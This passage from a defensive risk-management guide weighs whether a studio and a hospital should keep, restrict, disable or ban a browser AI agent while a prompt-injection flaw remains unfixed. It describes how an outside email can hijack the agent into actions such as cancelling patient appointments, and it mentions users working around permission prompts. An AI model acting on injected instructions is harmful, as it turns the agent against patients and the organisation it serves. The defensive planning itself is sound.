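| Net value if it restricts the agent | $2,300 | $22,000 |
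| Net value if it disables the agent | $0 | $0 |

On these figures the studio should keep the agent unchanged and the hospital should restrict it.

The chance of an attack is the least certain input. A vendor's published success rate can't supply it, because that rate covers only attacks that reach the agent, not how many people will try. The team can instead work out how much the chance would have to change to alter the answer. For the hospital, restriction is the best option anywhere between 1% and 16%, so its security team only needs to agree that the true chance probably lies in that range. A smaller change would alter the studio's answer. If the chance were 1% instead of 0.5%, restricting the agent would be worth $2,200 and keeping it unchanged $2,000.

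The hospital's decision depends more on the loss that remains after the restriction than on the likelihood of an attack. If a hijacked agent could still do $1 million of damage, perhaps because someone forgot that it was signed in to a shared drive, restricting it would have a net value of −$18,000, and disabling it would be better. The two options break even at a remaining loss of $640,000. An hour spent testing the restriction would therefore help the hospital more than an hour spent refining its estimate of the likelihood.

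The length of the wait for a fix changes the ranking of the options only when a measure has a set-up cost. Otherwise, doubling the wait roughly doubles both the value of using the agent and the chance of an attack, so the ranking stays the same. Suppose the hospital had to spend $30,000 of staff time setting up the restriction. Over four weeks it would lose $8,000 by restricting the agent, so disabling it would be cheaper. Over eight weeks the hospital would gain about $14,000 from the restriction. When set-up is expensive, an organisation therefore has more reason to disable the agent temporarily if a fix is due soon, and to build a lasting restriction if the fix has no date.

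Expected value can also be a poor guide for an organisation that could not survive the worst case. Restricting the agent costs the studio $700 in expected value but cuts the largest loss from $200,000 to $20,000. An owner who would have to close after losing $200,000 might sensibly pay that, much as people buy insurance. The loss should also include harm to clients and patients, who get none of the benefit from the agent. Some of that harm is hard to express in dollars, and a hospital might reasonably refuse any option in which a hijacked agent could cancel urgent appointments, even if that option had the highest expected value.

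### Should an organisation ban agents altogether?

Some organisations will prefer a general ban to deciding on each flaw separately. A ban is easy to explain and covers flaws that nobody has reported. It also suits prompt injection, which affects every agent that reads outside content and so can't be avoided by switching vendors.

Official advice favours limiting agents over banning them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping them to low-risk tasks, and David C proposes restrictions written in ordinary code.

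The main practical objection to a ban is that staff may move to tools the organisation does not manage. A clerk who is used to finishing her referrals by lunchtime with an agent might install one on her own laptop and sign in to her work mail there. The hospital would then have no list of permitted sites, no activity log and no way to turn the agent off. People work around controls that slow them down, as some Claude Code users do with permission prompts, though that does not show how many clerks would defy a ban. But even one employee's choice of tool can put an organisation at risk. The attacker who broke into Vercel started with an AI tool that an employee used, and a company can disconnect such a tool quickly only if it knows about it.

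Supporters of bans can reply that organisations can enforce them with technical controls. Administrators can block the extension on company computers, refuse new connections to company accounts, and require a managed device for access to mail. The clerk could then not open her work mailbox on her own laptop. A determined employee could still copy text into a chatbot, but that would not let the chatbot cancel appointments.

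The objection is therefore strongest against a ban that is not enforced, and the reply works best for organisations that control their devices and accounts, as the hospital probably does. The studio probably does not, since people may work on their own laptops, and it would get more protection by offering an approved agent in a separate profile. Even the hospital should give its clerks another way to finish the work on time, because they will still be under the pressure that led them to use the agent.

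A ban can also cover only some uses or some staff. The hospital could forbid agents in the booking system but allow them for public web research. It might let a few trained staff test the agent on invented records, so that the hospital has some experience to draw on when it reviews the ban.

### What to write down

Temporary measures tend to outlast the reasons for them. Someone who finds a blocked extension a year later may remove the block because nobody remembers its purpose, or leave it for the same reason. CISA's directive requires agencies to set out clear roles, checks that measures are in force, and internal tracking, according to Inside Privacy. Most organisations can manage this for an agent on a single page. The hospital's might read:

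| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | An outside email can take over the browser agent. Working demonstration public, no known attacks, no fix date. Facts checked 2 March. |
| Owner | Head of information security. The deputy decides in her absence. |
| Measure | Agent blocked from outside mail, shared documents from outsiders and the booking system. Applied centrally to all 200 users. |
| Test | On 3 March the security team sent the demonstration email and four variations. The agent could not open any of them. |
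| Accepted cost | Clerks book appointments by hand. Outpatient manager agreed on 3 March. |
| Review date | 16 March, or the same day if anyone reports an attack. |
| If attacks begin | Disable the agent for everyone, save its task history, then check sent mail and shared files. |
| Condition for restoring access | See below. |

The owner should be a named person with the authority to switch the agent off, because a committee may not meet before the attack does damage. The owner should not be the person who most needs the agent's output. If the owner misses the review date, the restriction should stay in place.

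The condition for restoring access needs the most care. A good condition is one that the hospital can test: the vendor has changed the code so that the agent cannot act on instructions in outside mail, and the original attack and new variations of it all fail. "When the vendor fixes it" is too vague, since vendors also call partial measures "fixed" or "resolved".

The vendor may never meet that condition for prompt injection, so the record should include another that the hospital can meet by itself. For example, the hospital could restore the agent's access to the booking system once that system holds each of the agent's changes until a clerk confirms it on a screen the agent cannot control. The screen would have to show the patient's name, the old appointment and the new one, so that the clerk could recognise a change nobody requested.
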